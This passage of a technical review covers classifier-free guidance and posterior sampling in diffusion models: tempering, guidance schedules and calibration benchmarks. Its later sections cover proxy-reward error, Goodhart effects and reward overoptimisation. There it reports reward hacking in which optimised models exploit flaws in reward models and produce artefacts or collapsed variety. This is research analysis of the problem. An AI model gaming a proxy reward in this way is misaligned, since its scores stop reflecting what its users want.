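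With these assumptions, the guided velocity is that of an enlarged mixture, whose modes lie γ times as far from μ and have γ times the variance. Producing this enlarged mixture would require starting noise with γ times the usual variance. The sampler starts from ordinary noise, so outputs that come from small starting noise are too common. The exact density is the enlarged mixture multiplied by a weight proportional to

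exp(−((γ − 1)/(2γ)) × ‖z(x)‖²)

where z(x) is the starting noise that leads to x. The weight is greatest for the output produced from zero noise. Guidance therefore exaggerates the features that distinguish each mode and also favours outputs similar to this central one.

In this model, samples concentrate around the central output only up to a limit, however high γ goes, whereas in the earlier Gaussian example the variance shrinks to zero. The results differ because this model assumes equal covariances. With a single mode and equal covariances, V′ = V, so the rule V × (V′/V)^γ leaves the variance unchanged and only the mean moves. Pfrommer and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, since outputs without a label should vary more than outputs with one, and they see their result as complementing those for single Gaussians.

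They checked the predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX-Klein-9B and diffusion transformers they had trained on ImageNet. As γ rose, clusters of samples moved along the predicted directions but showed no net movement along random ones. They also chose prompts whose images split almost evenly between two types at γ = 1, such as a subject facing left or right. The type obtained from near-zero starting noise became more common at higher γ, but the other did not disappear. Starting from exactly zero noise often produced badly distorted images, so they removed only the coarse structure of the noise, which makes this test approximate.

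### Models that fill in masked tokens

Some diffusion models work on sequences of discrete tokens, such as words. Noising replaces tokens with a mask symbol, and sampling reveals them again. There is no gradient to scale, so guidance changes the rate at which each token appears:

(rate without the label)^(1−γ) × (rate with the label)^γ

*What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) solves this process exactly for short sequences. For a single token, the sampler produces the tempered distribution at every γ, because it goes straight from the mask to the finished output. For two tokens, it generally doesn't, because the sampler reveals one token while the other is still hidden. It computes the first token's rates by summing over all possible values of the second, which again puts the power outside the average.

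Suppose one class contains the phrases "hot tea" and "cold milk", another contains "hot soup" and "green tea", and all four are equally common. The classes share no phrases, so tempering the first class leaves each of its phrases at 50%. But "hot" and "tea" also occur in the second class, unlike "cold" and "milk". At γ = 5, the first token sampled is therefore 16 times as likely to come from "cold milk" as from "hot tea", and that token determines the other. The sampler produces "hot tea" only 1 time in 17.

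If the classes share no tokens in either position, guidance has no effect on the outputs. In the continuous case, by contrast, samples move to the edge even when the classes are completely separate. When some outputs belong to both classes, guidance makes them rarer, and their probability falls to zero as γ grows. He and colleagues also find that high scales make the tokens appear much more abruptly during sampling, which they think explains why their 50-step sampler became less accurate.

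### Why people still use high scales

People turn up the guidance scale mainly because the pictures look better. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) introduced DiT-XL/2, an image model that takes a class label. The table gives the paper's results for classifier-free guidance on 256 by 256 pixel ImageNet images. Precision, the counterpart of recall, is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones.

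| γ | FID | Inception score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.62 | 121.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.25 | 3.22 | 201.8 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 1.5 | 2.27 | 278.2 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

FID improves by a factor of four even though recall falls. With perfect scores, γ = 1 would reproduce the distribution of real images in each class, and no other scale could match it better. The gain in FID must therefore come from guidance compensating for errors in the trained model. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a one-dimensional example in which the denoiser is perfect and guidance is strictly harmful.

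Researchers haven't settled how guidance compensates for these errors. Pfrommer and colleagues attribute the effect to the model without the label being worse, since guidance moves samples away from what it would produce. A related method called autoguidance replaces the unlabelled model with a weaker version of the main one. If this explanation is right, better models should gain less from guidance. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) reports results consistent with this for a newer model, which has an FID of 1.51 without guidance and 1.13 with it, also on 256 by 256 pixel ImageNet images.

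The benefit to image quality is thus separate from the strength of the reward. Raising γ from 1 to 1.5 may produce better pictures of corgis, but that is not evidence that the samples follow the tempered posterior.

### Changing the scale during sampling

A sampler can vary the guidance scale with the noise level. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that guidance is most harmful early in sampling, when the noise is high, and has little effect near the end. In their one-dimensional example, guidance with γ = 6 throughout almost eliminated one of two modes. Turning guidance off at high noise levels brought the mode back.

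They therefore apply guidance only in a middle interval and set γ = 1 elsewhere. On ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels, this improved the best FID of EDM2-XXL, a leading image model at the time, from 1.81 to 1.40. The best scale rose from 1.2 to 2.0, but the sampler used it in only 6 of its 32 steps. For DiT-XL/2, FID improved from 3.04 to 2.40. Recall rose while precision stayed nearly the same, so the gain came mainly from restored variety. In Stable Diffusion XL, the interval reduced oversaturated colours and made compositions more varied while keeping the images crisp.

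The team chose the interval and scale by searching for the best score, so the method is a way to improve images and makes no attempt to sample the tempered posterior. The Gaussian example shows how different the two aims can be. To reach the posterior for λ = 5 from the exact guidance term for λ = 1, the scale must be

γₜ = 5 (1 + 2v) / (1 + 10v)

The guidance this formula requires starts at 1.36, reaches 1.67 when v = 0.5 and rises to 5 at the end, much like the damping schedule described earlier. Both schedules guide weakly at high noise. But the interval method turns the extra guidance off at low noise, where the formula requires the most.

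Jiang and Ma use their exact formula to design another schedule. In the standard noise schedule, the noise rate β(t), which equals g(t)², is about 200 times higher at the noisy end than at the clean end. With a constant scale, the correction in their formula therefore gives far more weight to the noisy end. Their schedule is

γ(t) = 1 + C (γ − 1) σₜ² αₜ / β(t)

Dividing by β(t) evens out the weights over time. The factor αₜ reduces guidance when the state is almost pure noise, and σₜ² reduces it near the end, where small errors in the predicted noise become large errors in the score. The constant C keeps the average scale the same as in ordinary guidance. Weighting all times equally is a heuristic, since the guidance term also changes along each path, so the case for this schedule depends on the experiments.

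On the ten-point circle, a version of the schedule without the σₜ² factor sampled the four favoured points much more evenly than a constant scale did. At γ = 9, the rarest of the four appeared 0.81 times as often as the most common, compared with 0.099 times for the constant scale. Jiang and Ma then tested the full schedule on three versions of Stable Diffusion. The table gives results for version 1.5, with 1,000 prompts and eight network evaluations per image. Higher ImageReward scores are better, and real photographs have a saturation of 0.33.

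| Average γ | Schedule | FID | ImageReward | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Constant | 67.7 | −0.10 | 0.26 |
| 7 | Varying | 67.9 | −0.12 | 0.23 |
| 23 | Constant | 82.3 | −0.33 | 0.47 |
| 23 | Varying | 74.5 | 0.03 | 0.33 |

At a scale of 7, the two schedules gave images of almost equal quality, and the varying one gave somewhat more diverse images. At 23, the varying schedule avoided much of the damage, including the garish colours, but FID was still worse than at 7. Guidance restricted to a fixed interval did worse than a constant scale in this test, with an FID of 110.9 at a scale of 23. Jiang and Ma did not tune the interval for each model, and they raised the scale inside it to keep the average the same.

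## Do real guided models lose variety and calibration?

Nobody can write down the posterior of a large image model, so checking a real guided sampler is harder than checking the Gaussian and two-mode examples. Some researchers compare the sampler with a model trained for the same task. Others choose problems small enough that a slower, established method can draw correct posterior samples, then test whether the guided outputs match those samples.

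### Super-resolution on ImageNet

*Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling* compares diffusion posterior sampling with StableSR, a super-resolution model built on Stable Diffusion. The task was to recover 512 by 512 pixel ImageNet photographs from copies shrunk eightfold in each direction. StableSR takes the small image as an input, so its score should be close to the exact guided score.

In practice, diffusion posterior sampling usually takes the plain distance between the measurement y and F(x̂), the measurement that the average ending would produce, and multiplies it by a number ζ that the user tunes. The Gaussian log-likelihood instead uses the squared distance divided by the noise variance. Burns and Fridovich-Keil point out that using the plain distance replaces the Gaussian likelihood with one that falls exponentially with distance. The instrument's noise level, which should fix λ,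 no longer appears in the formula. Even an exact sampler for this reward would therefore not sample the original posterior.

The table shows image quality and the size of the average score over 1,000 samples of starting noise.

| Method | FID | Size of the average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion posterior sampling, ζ = 0.05 | 131.0 | 0.41 |
| Diffusion posterior sampling, ζ = 0.3 | 150.5 | 0.51 |
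| Diffusion posterior sampling, ζ = 1.2 | 133.0 | 1.47 |
| Diffusion posterior sampling, ζ = 4.8 | 58.5 | 5.86 |
| StableSR | 29.1 | 0.39 |
| No guidance | – | 0.40 |

The method produced good images only at ζ = 4.8, where its score was much further from StableSR's than the unguided score was. The guided score was slightly closer than the unguided one only at ζ = 0.05, and only in the noisier part of the run. To check the reference, the researchers trained a ControlNet, a different network for the same task. Its score was much closer to StableSR's than the unguided score was, so the large error is unlikely to be specific to StableSR.

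The average score is a second test. For any density p, the average of ∇ log p over samples from p is the integral of ∇p, which is zero. At the start of sampling, the exact guidance term is also close to zero, because the noisy state contains almost no information about the finished image. StableSR and the unguided model both gave a practical baseline of about 0.4. At ζ = 4.8, the average score was about 15 times as large, so guidance was already pushing the samples strongly in the same direction.

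The researchers measured variety by drawing 50 samples with each method and averaging the standard deviation across pixels. The result was 0.045 for diffusion posterior sampling. The paper reports 0.3939 for StableSR, but it gives the same figure for StableSR's average score, so one of the two may be a copying error. A deviation that large would also be surprising for images that must all shrink to the same small picture. The example images show more variation from StableSR, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

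### Does the method seek a peak?

The paper's explanation is that diffusion posterior sampling tries to move to the most probable next state at each step instead of drawing one at random. This would make it closer to MAP estimation than to posterior sampling, and would explain the wrong score and the low variety. Guidance that is too strong would also explain both.

Samples can have little variety and still be far from the posterior's peak. In the Gaussian example with a = 3 and λ = 5, approximate guidance with a deterministic sampler gave almost identical outputs, but they were about 2.5 posterior standard deviations from the peak.

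Choosing a peak at each step does not necessarily remove variety either. The local MAP method of Zhang and colleagues chooses a peak at each step, but it keeps the posterior's full variety in the Gaussian settings where it coincides with posterior sampling.

Outside those settings, the two methods generally differ, but local MAP still may not reach the posterior's highest peak, even though its individual steps can be called "peak-seeking". Each step searches for the most probable output given the current noisy state, which depends on the starting noise and all the earlier steps.

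*Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling* also tests its hypothesis by making the method maximise more thoroughly. The modified sampler takes several gradient steps toward the measurement at each noise level. After each one, it rescales the state so that it lies about as far from the step's centre as nearly all random draws would. This improved the restored images considerably. The result supports using stronger optimisation to restore images, but it doesn't establish that the original method was seeking a peak, because a better fit to the measurement could have improved the images either way.

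### A classifier as a test of calibration

When correct posterior samples are available, a classifier two-sample test can compare them with a sampler's outputs. It trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart, using equal numbers of samples from each. An accuracy of 0.5 is ideal because the classifier is doing no better than guessing, and an accuracy of 1 means it separates the sets perfectly.

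The accuracy also gives a lower bound on the error. If the classifier achieves accuracy A on new samples, some set of outputs has a probability that differs between the two distributions by at least 2A − 1. In the Gaussian example with a = 3 and λ = 1, the best possible classifier could distinguish approximate guidance from the posterior with accuracy 0.71 for the stochastic sampler and 0.91 for the deterministic one.

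Geyfman and colleagues ran this test on five problems from a standard Bayesian inference benchmark, with 10,000 reference samples for each. In the first two, the unknown is the mean of a ten-dimensional Gaussian, with a Gaussian prior in one and a uniform prior in the other. In the third, five unknowns determine the mean and covariance of the data nonlinearly. In the fourth, the data come from a mixture of a narrow and a broad Gaussian with the same unknown mean. In the fifth, the posterior consists of two crescents.

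The priors have simple formulas, so the samplers could use exact average endings instead of a trained network's predictions. The team also tuned the guidance scale of the older methods over six orders of magnitude and kept the best result. Therefore, neither network errors nor a poorly chosen scale can explain the differences below.

| Method | Gaussian prior | Uniform prior | Nonlinear | Mixture | Crescents | Average |
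|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion posterior sampling | 0.633 | 0.641 | 0.998 | 0.812 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Loss-guided diffusion | 0.621 | 0.558 | 0.894 | 0.820 | 0.854 | 0.750 |
| Calibrated guidance | 0.505 | 0.513 | 0.584 | 0.507 | 0.525 | 0.527 |
| No-U-Turn sampler | 0.514 | 0.511 | 0.627 | 0.512 | 0.603 | 0.553 |

Calibrated guidance is the team's own method, which averages the likelihood over many sampled endings. The No-U-Turn sampler is a widely used statistical method that doesn't involve diffusion. On the nonlinear problem, the classifier could identify almost every output of diffusion posterior sampling. Even on the first problem, where the prior and likelihood are both Gaussian, a clear error remained after tuning the scale. This fits the earlier finding that a fixed change in guidance strength can't correct both the mean and the variance.

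More computation generally didn't help the older methods. Each could use up to 100,000 likelihood evaluations per run, but loss-guided diffusion did best on the mixture problem with 10 steps and 10 samples per step. At one noise level of that problem, the team also varied the number of samples used to estimate the average ending given the measurement. With more samples, the random error of every method shrank toward zero, but the systematic error did so only for the calibrated estimators, as expected from the theorems on bias.

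### Does the truth fall where the samples say it should?

A classifier's accuracy doesn't show whether the samples are too narrow, too spread out or in the wrong place. Coverage tests can distinguish the first two. *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion-Posterior-Sampling Algorithms* (Zach, Haouchat and Unser, 2026) applies one to signals of 64 numbers, each equal to the previous one plus a random jump. A Gibbs sampler, which repeatedly redraws some variables while holding the others fixed, supplies correct posterior samples. The four tasks are removing noise, undoing blur, filling in missing values and reconstructing a signal from part of its Fourier transform.

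For a coverage level of 90%, the test works as follows:

1. Generate a true signal and a noisy measurement of it.
2. Draw samples with the method under test and rank them by their exact posterior density.
3. Find the lowest density among the top 90% of the samples.
4. Count the true signal as covered if its density is at least that high.

Given the measurement, the true signal is a draw from the posterior, so a calibrated method should cover it in about 90% of trials. Lower coverage means the samples are too concentrated in high-density regions, and higher coverage means they are too spread out.

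For most types of signal, the coverage of diffusion posterior sampling was almost always zero, whatever the target level. The same was true of DiffPIR, which alternates between denoising and fitting the measurement. A third method, DPnP, which draws a random ending at each stage instead of using the average, came closest to the correct coverage but usually still fell short. Zach and colleagues conclude that none of the three is calibrated. They also cite an earlier study of images by Thong and colleagues, which found that diffusion-based methods often underestimate uncertainty.

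Zero coverage can occur with only a moderate loss of variety in each direction, without the samples collapsing to a point. Suppose the posterior is a standard Gaussian, and a sampler has the right mean but half the variance. In one dimension, its 90% region contains the truth about 76% of the time. In 64 dimensions, this falls below 1%, because squared distances from the mean add up over all the dimensions and the truth nearly always lies further from the mean than the samples do.

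The samples also didn't always lose variety. When most jumps were exactly zero, or when jumps had very heavy tails, diffusion posterior sampling usually produced samples that were too spread out, with coverage close to 100%. DiffPIR gave inconsistent results in these cases.

The researchers tuned each method with a learned denoiser, then replaced the denoiser with a much more accurate numerical calculation. DPnP improved, in one case by more than 10 decibels, but the other two methods sometimes got worse until the researchers retuned them. A setting that works well may therefore be partly compensating for a particular network's errors.

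### Why accurate reconstructions can hide the problem

In the same benchmark, diffusion posterior sampling often reconstructed signals accurately. For signals with Gaussian jumps, the average of its samples came within 0.12 to 0.15 decibels of the best possible estimate on all four tasks, which means its squared error was at most about 4% above the minimum. Yet the coverage of these signals was almost always zero. The average of the samples can be close to the correct posterior mean even when their spread is wrong.

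The accuracy of individual samples can be misleading too. Let V be the total variance of the posterior for a given measurement. If a sampler's outputs have variance S and their mean is a distance b from the posterior mean, the expected squared error of one output is

V + S + b²

An exact posterior sampler has S = V and b = 0, so its expected error is 2V. Always returning the posterior mean halves the expected error to V, an improvement of 3 decibels, but removes all variety. A sampler with half the correct variance and b² = V/2 has the same expected error as the exact sampler, so this measure can't be used to distinguish them.

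Diffusion posterior sampling and calibrated guidance differed greatly on the Bayesian inference benchmark, but they differed little in accuracy when reconstructing black-hole images from radio-telescope data. Geyfman and colleagues tested methods on 100 cases with known reference images. Diffusion posterior sampling averaged a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 25.86 decibels, and calibrated guidance with 512 sampled endings per step averaged 26.10. That gap corresponds to a squared error about 5% lower for calibrated guidance, while the standard deviation across cases was almost 4 decibels.

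The version published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has the same averages for that benchmark but adds a better black-hole result. With 65,536 sampled endings per step, calibrated guidance reached 27.08 decibels, which Geyfman and colleagues report as a new record. The calibrated method was therefore more accurate than the others once it used far more computation.

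Neither result shows that the black-hole samples are calibrated, because the test compares them with one reference image per case rather than with posterior samples. The 26.10-decibel run with the original diffusion model also used a guidance scale of 0.003, which gave the measurement much less weight than it has in the stated posterior. Even if that run had sampled its target distribution perfectly, it would not have shown calibration for the original problem.

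A less calibrated method can score better on visual quality. On fourfold super-resolution of ImageNet images, calibrated guidance had a better signal-to-noise ratio than diffusion posterior sampling (24.41 against 23.61 decibels) but a worse FID (40.7 against 30.7). The two methods used different diffusion models and different numbers of steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of calibration.

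### When the measurement leaves much of the image open

Failures are easier to see when many different images fit the measurement. In *ReGuidance*, Karan, Shah and Chen (2025) tested guided samplers on 256 × 256-pixel ImageNet photographs with a 191 × 191-pixel square hidden (56% of the picture). The outputs matched the visible pixels, so their reward was high, but the filled-in regions often looked unrealistic.

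A correct posterior sampler shouldn't have this problem if the prior is good. Suppose we draw images from the prior, hide part of each one, and sample the hidden part from the posterior. Across many images, the completed versions follow the prior, so they should look as realistic as the model's ordinary outputs. If many of them look unrealistic, that is evidence that the prior or the sampler is wrong, even if we can't calculate the posterior.

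The experiments suggest that at least part of the problem came from the sampler, because the same diffusion model could produce better completions. Karan and colleagues ran the unguided ODE backwards from the outputs of DAPS, a more recent guided sampler, to recover starting noise that leads to them. They then ran a deterministic version of diffusion posterior sampling from that noise. A measure of the distance between generated and real images fell from 1.10 to 0.63, and the completed images came closer to the originals.

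Applying the same procedure to outputs of diffusion posterior sampling worsened the realism measure from 0.72 to 1.11. The choice of starting noise matters, but this way of choosing it doesn't always help. Karan and colleagues aim for realistic images with high rewards and do not claim to sample the posterior.

### Where the errors arise during sampling

A comparison of finished outputs doesn't show when a sampler went wrong. The finite set of examples that Burns and Fridovich-Keil use as a prior makes it possible to check the middle of the run too. Each of the N examples, x⁽¹⁾ to x⁽ᴺ⁾, becomes a Gaussian bell when noise is added, so the posterior at any noise level has an exact formula:

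pₜ(xₜ | y) = w₁ × (bell centred on αₜ x⁽¹⁾) + … + w_N × (bell centred on αₜ x⁽ᴺ⁾)

Each bell has variance σₜ² in every direction, and its weight wᵢ is proportional to p(y | x⁽ⁱ⁾), the likelihood of the measurement if that example were the truth. The formula works for nonlinear measurements and doesn't require simulating the denoising process.

As the number of examples N grows, the result approaches the posterior for the full prior, with an error roughly proportional to 1/√N. Near the end of sampling, the bell curves become so narrow that the formula needs many more examples. Burns and Fridovich-Keil therefore use it mainly as a reference for the middle of the run, where they compare it with the states each sampler visits.

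In the comparison, samplers often had the wrong spread well before they finished. Methods that put a Gaussian around the average ending tended to settle on modes of the prior too early. In diffusion posterior sampling, the choice of ζ could give the measurement too much or too little influence at intermediate noise levels, so the final spread could depend on exactly when the run stopped.

Diffusion posterior sampling also passed through states that were improbable under both the prior and the posterior. These experiments used the exact score, which is still correct in such states. A trained network may estimate the score poorly there because it was trained on few of them, and this error would add to the one from the guidance approximation.

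## What happens when the reward itself is wrong?

A sampler that draws exactly from the posterior can still produce bad outputs if the reward is wrong. Someone who wants beautiful pictures usually has only a network's prediction of which pictures people find beautiful. Let R be the true reward, which measures what the user wants. The sampler instead uses a proxy, R + δ, where δ is the proxy's error. The posterior multiplies each output's probability by exp(λR) × exp(λδ), so it favours outputs that the proxy overrates as well as outputs that are good.

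### Independent Gaussian errors

Suppose the true reward R and the proxy's error δ are independent and Gaussian over the pretrained model's outputs. Multiplying a Gaussian density in z, with mean m and variance v, by exp(λz) gives a Gaussian with mean m + λv and the same variance. The posterior therefore raises the average true reward by λ Var R, the average error by λ Var δ, and the average proxy reward by their sum.

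If both variances are 1 and λ = 3, the proxy rises by 6 and the true reward by 3. The gap grows with λ, but the true reward never falls, and its distribution is the same as under the posterior for the correct reward. The harm is to other features of the output. If the proxy overrates saturated colours, for example, the pictures become more saturated, which doesn't make them more beautiful. This change also adds to the KL divergence from the pretrained model, which is 9 nats in total. With a perfect reward, the same divergence would have raised the true reward by 4.2 instead of 3.

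Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising*, give a formula for how far the proxy's posterior is from the correct one. If the proxy and the true reward are jointly Gaussian under the pretrained model, then

KL(proxy posterior ‖ correct posterior) = ½ λ² Var δ

The divergence is the same in the other direction. Only the variance of the error matters, because adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. Doubling λ quadruples the divergence. An equivalent form is

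KL(proxy posterior ‖ correct posterior) = (Var δ / Var R) × KL(pretrained model ‖ correct posterior)

If the error has a tenth of the true reward's variance, the proxy's posterior is a tenth as far from the correct posterior as the unguided model is. In the example with equal variances, the proxy's posterior and the unguided model are both 4.5 nats from the correct posterior, even though the proxy's posterior has the right amount of true reward.

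The formula also holds when R and δ are correlated. The true reward then changes by λ (Var R + Cov(R, δ)), so it falls if the proxy overrates bad outputs strongly enough.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Gaussian errors are rarely very large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when extreme errors are more common. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The paper calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t falls more slowly, as t grows, than any exponential e^(−ct) with c > 0.

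Suppose the error in the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. If a new distribution makes them occur 1% of the time, the average proxy reward rises by about 15, but the KL divergence from the pretrained model is only 0.15 nats. Making errors above 100,000 occur 0.01% of the time gives the same gain with a KL divergence of 0.0024 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed reward, some distribution achieves an average as high as we like with a KL divergence as small as we like. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a small divergence leaves its average almost unchanged.

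With such a proxy, the posterior doesn't exist because its normalising constant, the average of exp(λ × proxy), is infinite for every positive λ. The exponential grows faster than the tail shrinks. The KL-penalised objective has no maximum either, so the outcome of training depends on how the optimiser searches. Kwa and colleagues note that the search may not find the distributions with tiny KL divergence and no real improvement.

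Selecting outputs by their proxy reward can fail in the same way. Suppose we keep only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, and the proxy's errors are independent of the true reward and have much heavier tails. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the selected outputs returns to that of the original model, because nearly all the highest proxy rewards come from very large errors. If the independent errors instead have sufficiently light tails and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit.

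Light tails are not enough without independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which R follows N(0, 1), while the error follows N(0, 4) when R is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The highest proxies then nearly all belong to mediocre outputs, so selection can't raise the average true reward without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, since selection favours outputs at the top of the mediocre range.)

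Many rewards used for guidance can't have a heavy upper tail. A classifier's log-probability never exceeds zero, and the log-likelihood of a measurement with Gaussian noise also has a maximum, so their posteriors exist at every λ. It is less clear whether learned preference scores have heavy upper tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for text, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly Gaussian, but its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify.

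They also searched for strings that the larger model would overrate. The highest-scoring string got 2.24, while ordinary text averaged 0.33. A chat model that produced this string 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original model. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it can't rule out larger errors. Nobody has shown that image rewards behave the same way.

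### When more proxy reward means less true reward

The main experiment on proxy error used language models. To avoid the cost of human labels, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this "gold" model to compare pairs of texts and trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and measured the gold reward.

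The proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold reward followed

best-of-n: d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: d (α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and beyond d = α/β the outputs are worse than the original ones. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it with a new experiment up to n = 60,000.

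Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold reward to outputs unlike those on which the proxy was trained. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, for example, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Independent Gaussian errors in the proxy would make the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward, but wouldn't make it fall. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward fell less under optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size.

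Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence. It had much the same effect as stopping training early, although this may depend on the experimental settings. The penalty limits how far the model moves, whether the change is a real improvement or an error.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 candidate answers to each.

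This study is particularly relevant to guidance because it tested a close approximation to the posterior as well as best-of-n. The team weighted each candidate by exp(λ × proxy) and calculated the average gold reward directly, without a denoising approximation. For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.1% of the variation in the highest gold reward under this weighting, and 99.2% under best-of-n. A curve in log M fitted almost as well for that proxy, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

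A simple model of selection explains why extra comparisons help so slowly. Suppose each possible answer has an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and tell us nothing about the others. The best of 2M Gaussian draws is at most about σ√(2 log 2M) above average. Aouad and colleagues combine this with the limit set by the KL divergence K:

gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

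Here p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, increasing M from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 10%. At the larger M, moving more than about 13 nats from the original model can't raise the limit on true reward. Real reward models can generalise between similar answers, which this theoretical model doesn't allow, so 13 nats is not a safe setting for image guidance.

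### How guidance finds the errors

Guidance applies the reward model to inputs unlike those it was trained on. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* that aesthetic predictors and ImageReward usually learn from clean, finished images. Diffusion posterior sampling applies such a network to the average of all the images the current noisy sample could become, which is blurry early in sampling. The network still returns a score and a gradient, but both may be unreliable even if the network is accurate on real photographs.

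An error can also affect the gradient more than the score. Suppose the error is a weighted sum of the 12,288 numbers in a small image, with weights of equal size and random signs. If we raise or lower each number at random by the same small amount, the effects mostly cancel out. Choosing each direction to match the gradient makes the effects add up, and the score changes about 111 times as much as it typically does for a random change. Adversarial attacks exploit the same effect, and guidance adds a gradient like this at every denoising step.

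Exact guidance gives some protection against a wrong reward, because the posterior multiplies exp(λ × proxy) by the probability of the finished output under the pretrained model. If that model produces a certain noise pattern once in 10²⁰ images, λ times the proxy must be 46 higher for that pattern than for ordinary images to make up for its rarity. Approximate guidance can miss this penalty, because it scores a predicted final output without accounting for how likely the model is to produce it.

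Nguyen, Blondé and Kalousis (2026), in *Stein Diffusion Guidance*, derive a bound that contains the missing penalty. Let q be any guess at the distribution of endings from the noisy state xₜ. Leaving out a term that the paper adds to favour unusual outputs, the bound is

log hₜ(xₜ) ≥ λ × (average reward under q) − KL(q ‖ true distribution of endings)

The usual methods keep the reward term and drop the KL term. If q includes endings that the model is very unlikely to produce, the reward term alone can greatly overestimate what is achievable from xₜ.

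The problem is worst in regions with little training data, where the predicted endings and the classifier's gradients are less reliable. Nguyen and colleagues search these regions for unusual drug molecules. Their method predicts several endings and moves them in the direction that most quickly reduces the KL term, while a repulsive force keeps them apart. It then adds noise to return them to the current noise level and computes the guidance. The reward network is unchanged, but it receives more realistic inputs. Nguyen and colleagues report better results than standard guidance on image tasks and on designing small molecules that bind to proteins.

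### Evidence from image models

Nobody has a gold reward for image quality, so researchers optimise one score and check the images with other scores. Kim and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table shows their results when the target was PickScore, a network trained on people's choices between images. HPSv2 is a preference model like ImageReward.

| Method | PickScore (target) | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 |
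|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.218 | 0.339 | 5.232 | 0.279 |
| Direct noise optimisation | 0.289 | 0.396 | 5.075 | 0.290 |
| DAS | 0.258 | 0.871 | 5.382 | 0.289 |
| Text-embedding optimisation | 0.315 | 0.946 | 5.431 | 0.294 |

Direct noise optimisation adjusts the sampling noise along the reward's gradient. It raised PickScore, the target, by a third, but the aesthetic score fell and ImageReward hardly improved. DAS, which guides many samples at once and keeps the promising ones, raised PickScore less and ImageReward more. Kim and colleagues' own method, which adjusts a text embedding, had the highest values on all four scores. Depending on the method, a high target score can therefore come with high values on the other scores. Kim and colleagues think that changes to a text embedding alter the content of an image, whereas changes to the noise can create meaningless patterns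 that the reward network scores highly.

Karczewski and colleagues' work on semantic noising makes a similar comparison for guidance, using a model that applies the reward to a summary of the image's content. At moderate strength, the model matched diffusion posterior sampling and best-of-16 on the target aesthetic score, but scored higher than both on two other aesthetic predictors. Best-of-16 never uses the reward's gradient, so the gradient can't be the only reason for such differences.

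The other scores in these tests are also proxies. If they all overrate glossy pictures, a glossier picture will look like a real improvement.

Much of the other evidence comes from fine-tuning, where training on the same rewards changes the model's weights. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL on PickScore and HPSv2. After training on PickScore, the larger model produced high-scoring pictures of an astronaut on a rainbow unicorn, but their poses and backgrounds were nearly identical.

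Jena and colleagues argue that better rewards would not solve this problem. They prove that, even with a perfect reward, maximising average reward alone leads to the same collapse that Korbak and colleagues described for text. A KL penalty prevents it in principle, but the right strength was hard to find. The larger model produced good images with a penalty coefficient of 10, while the smaller one broke down at that value and did best at 0.1. Each setting required a separate training run of 32 GPU-hours.

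Their alternative uses the original model's score early in sampling and gradually switches to the fine-tuned model's score. Because the early steps determine which mode an image belongs to, this keeps much of the original model's variety. In a user study, the method improved the variety and quality of the images.

Other failures depend on the particular reward. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) trained a model on GenEval, an automatic test of whether an image contains the requested objects. The model drew the right objects but often left out the background, which GenEval doesn't check. Rewards based on human preferences led to recurring styles, colours and layouts. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found unrealistic images full of artefacts under a wide range of rewards. It also describes an earlier hypothesis that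 methods using the reward's gradient, which would include guidance, are more prone to such failures.

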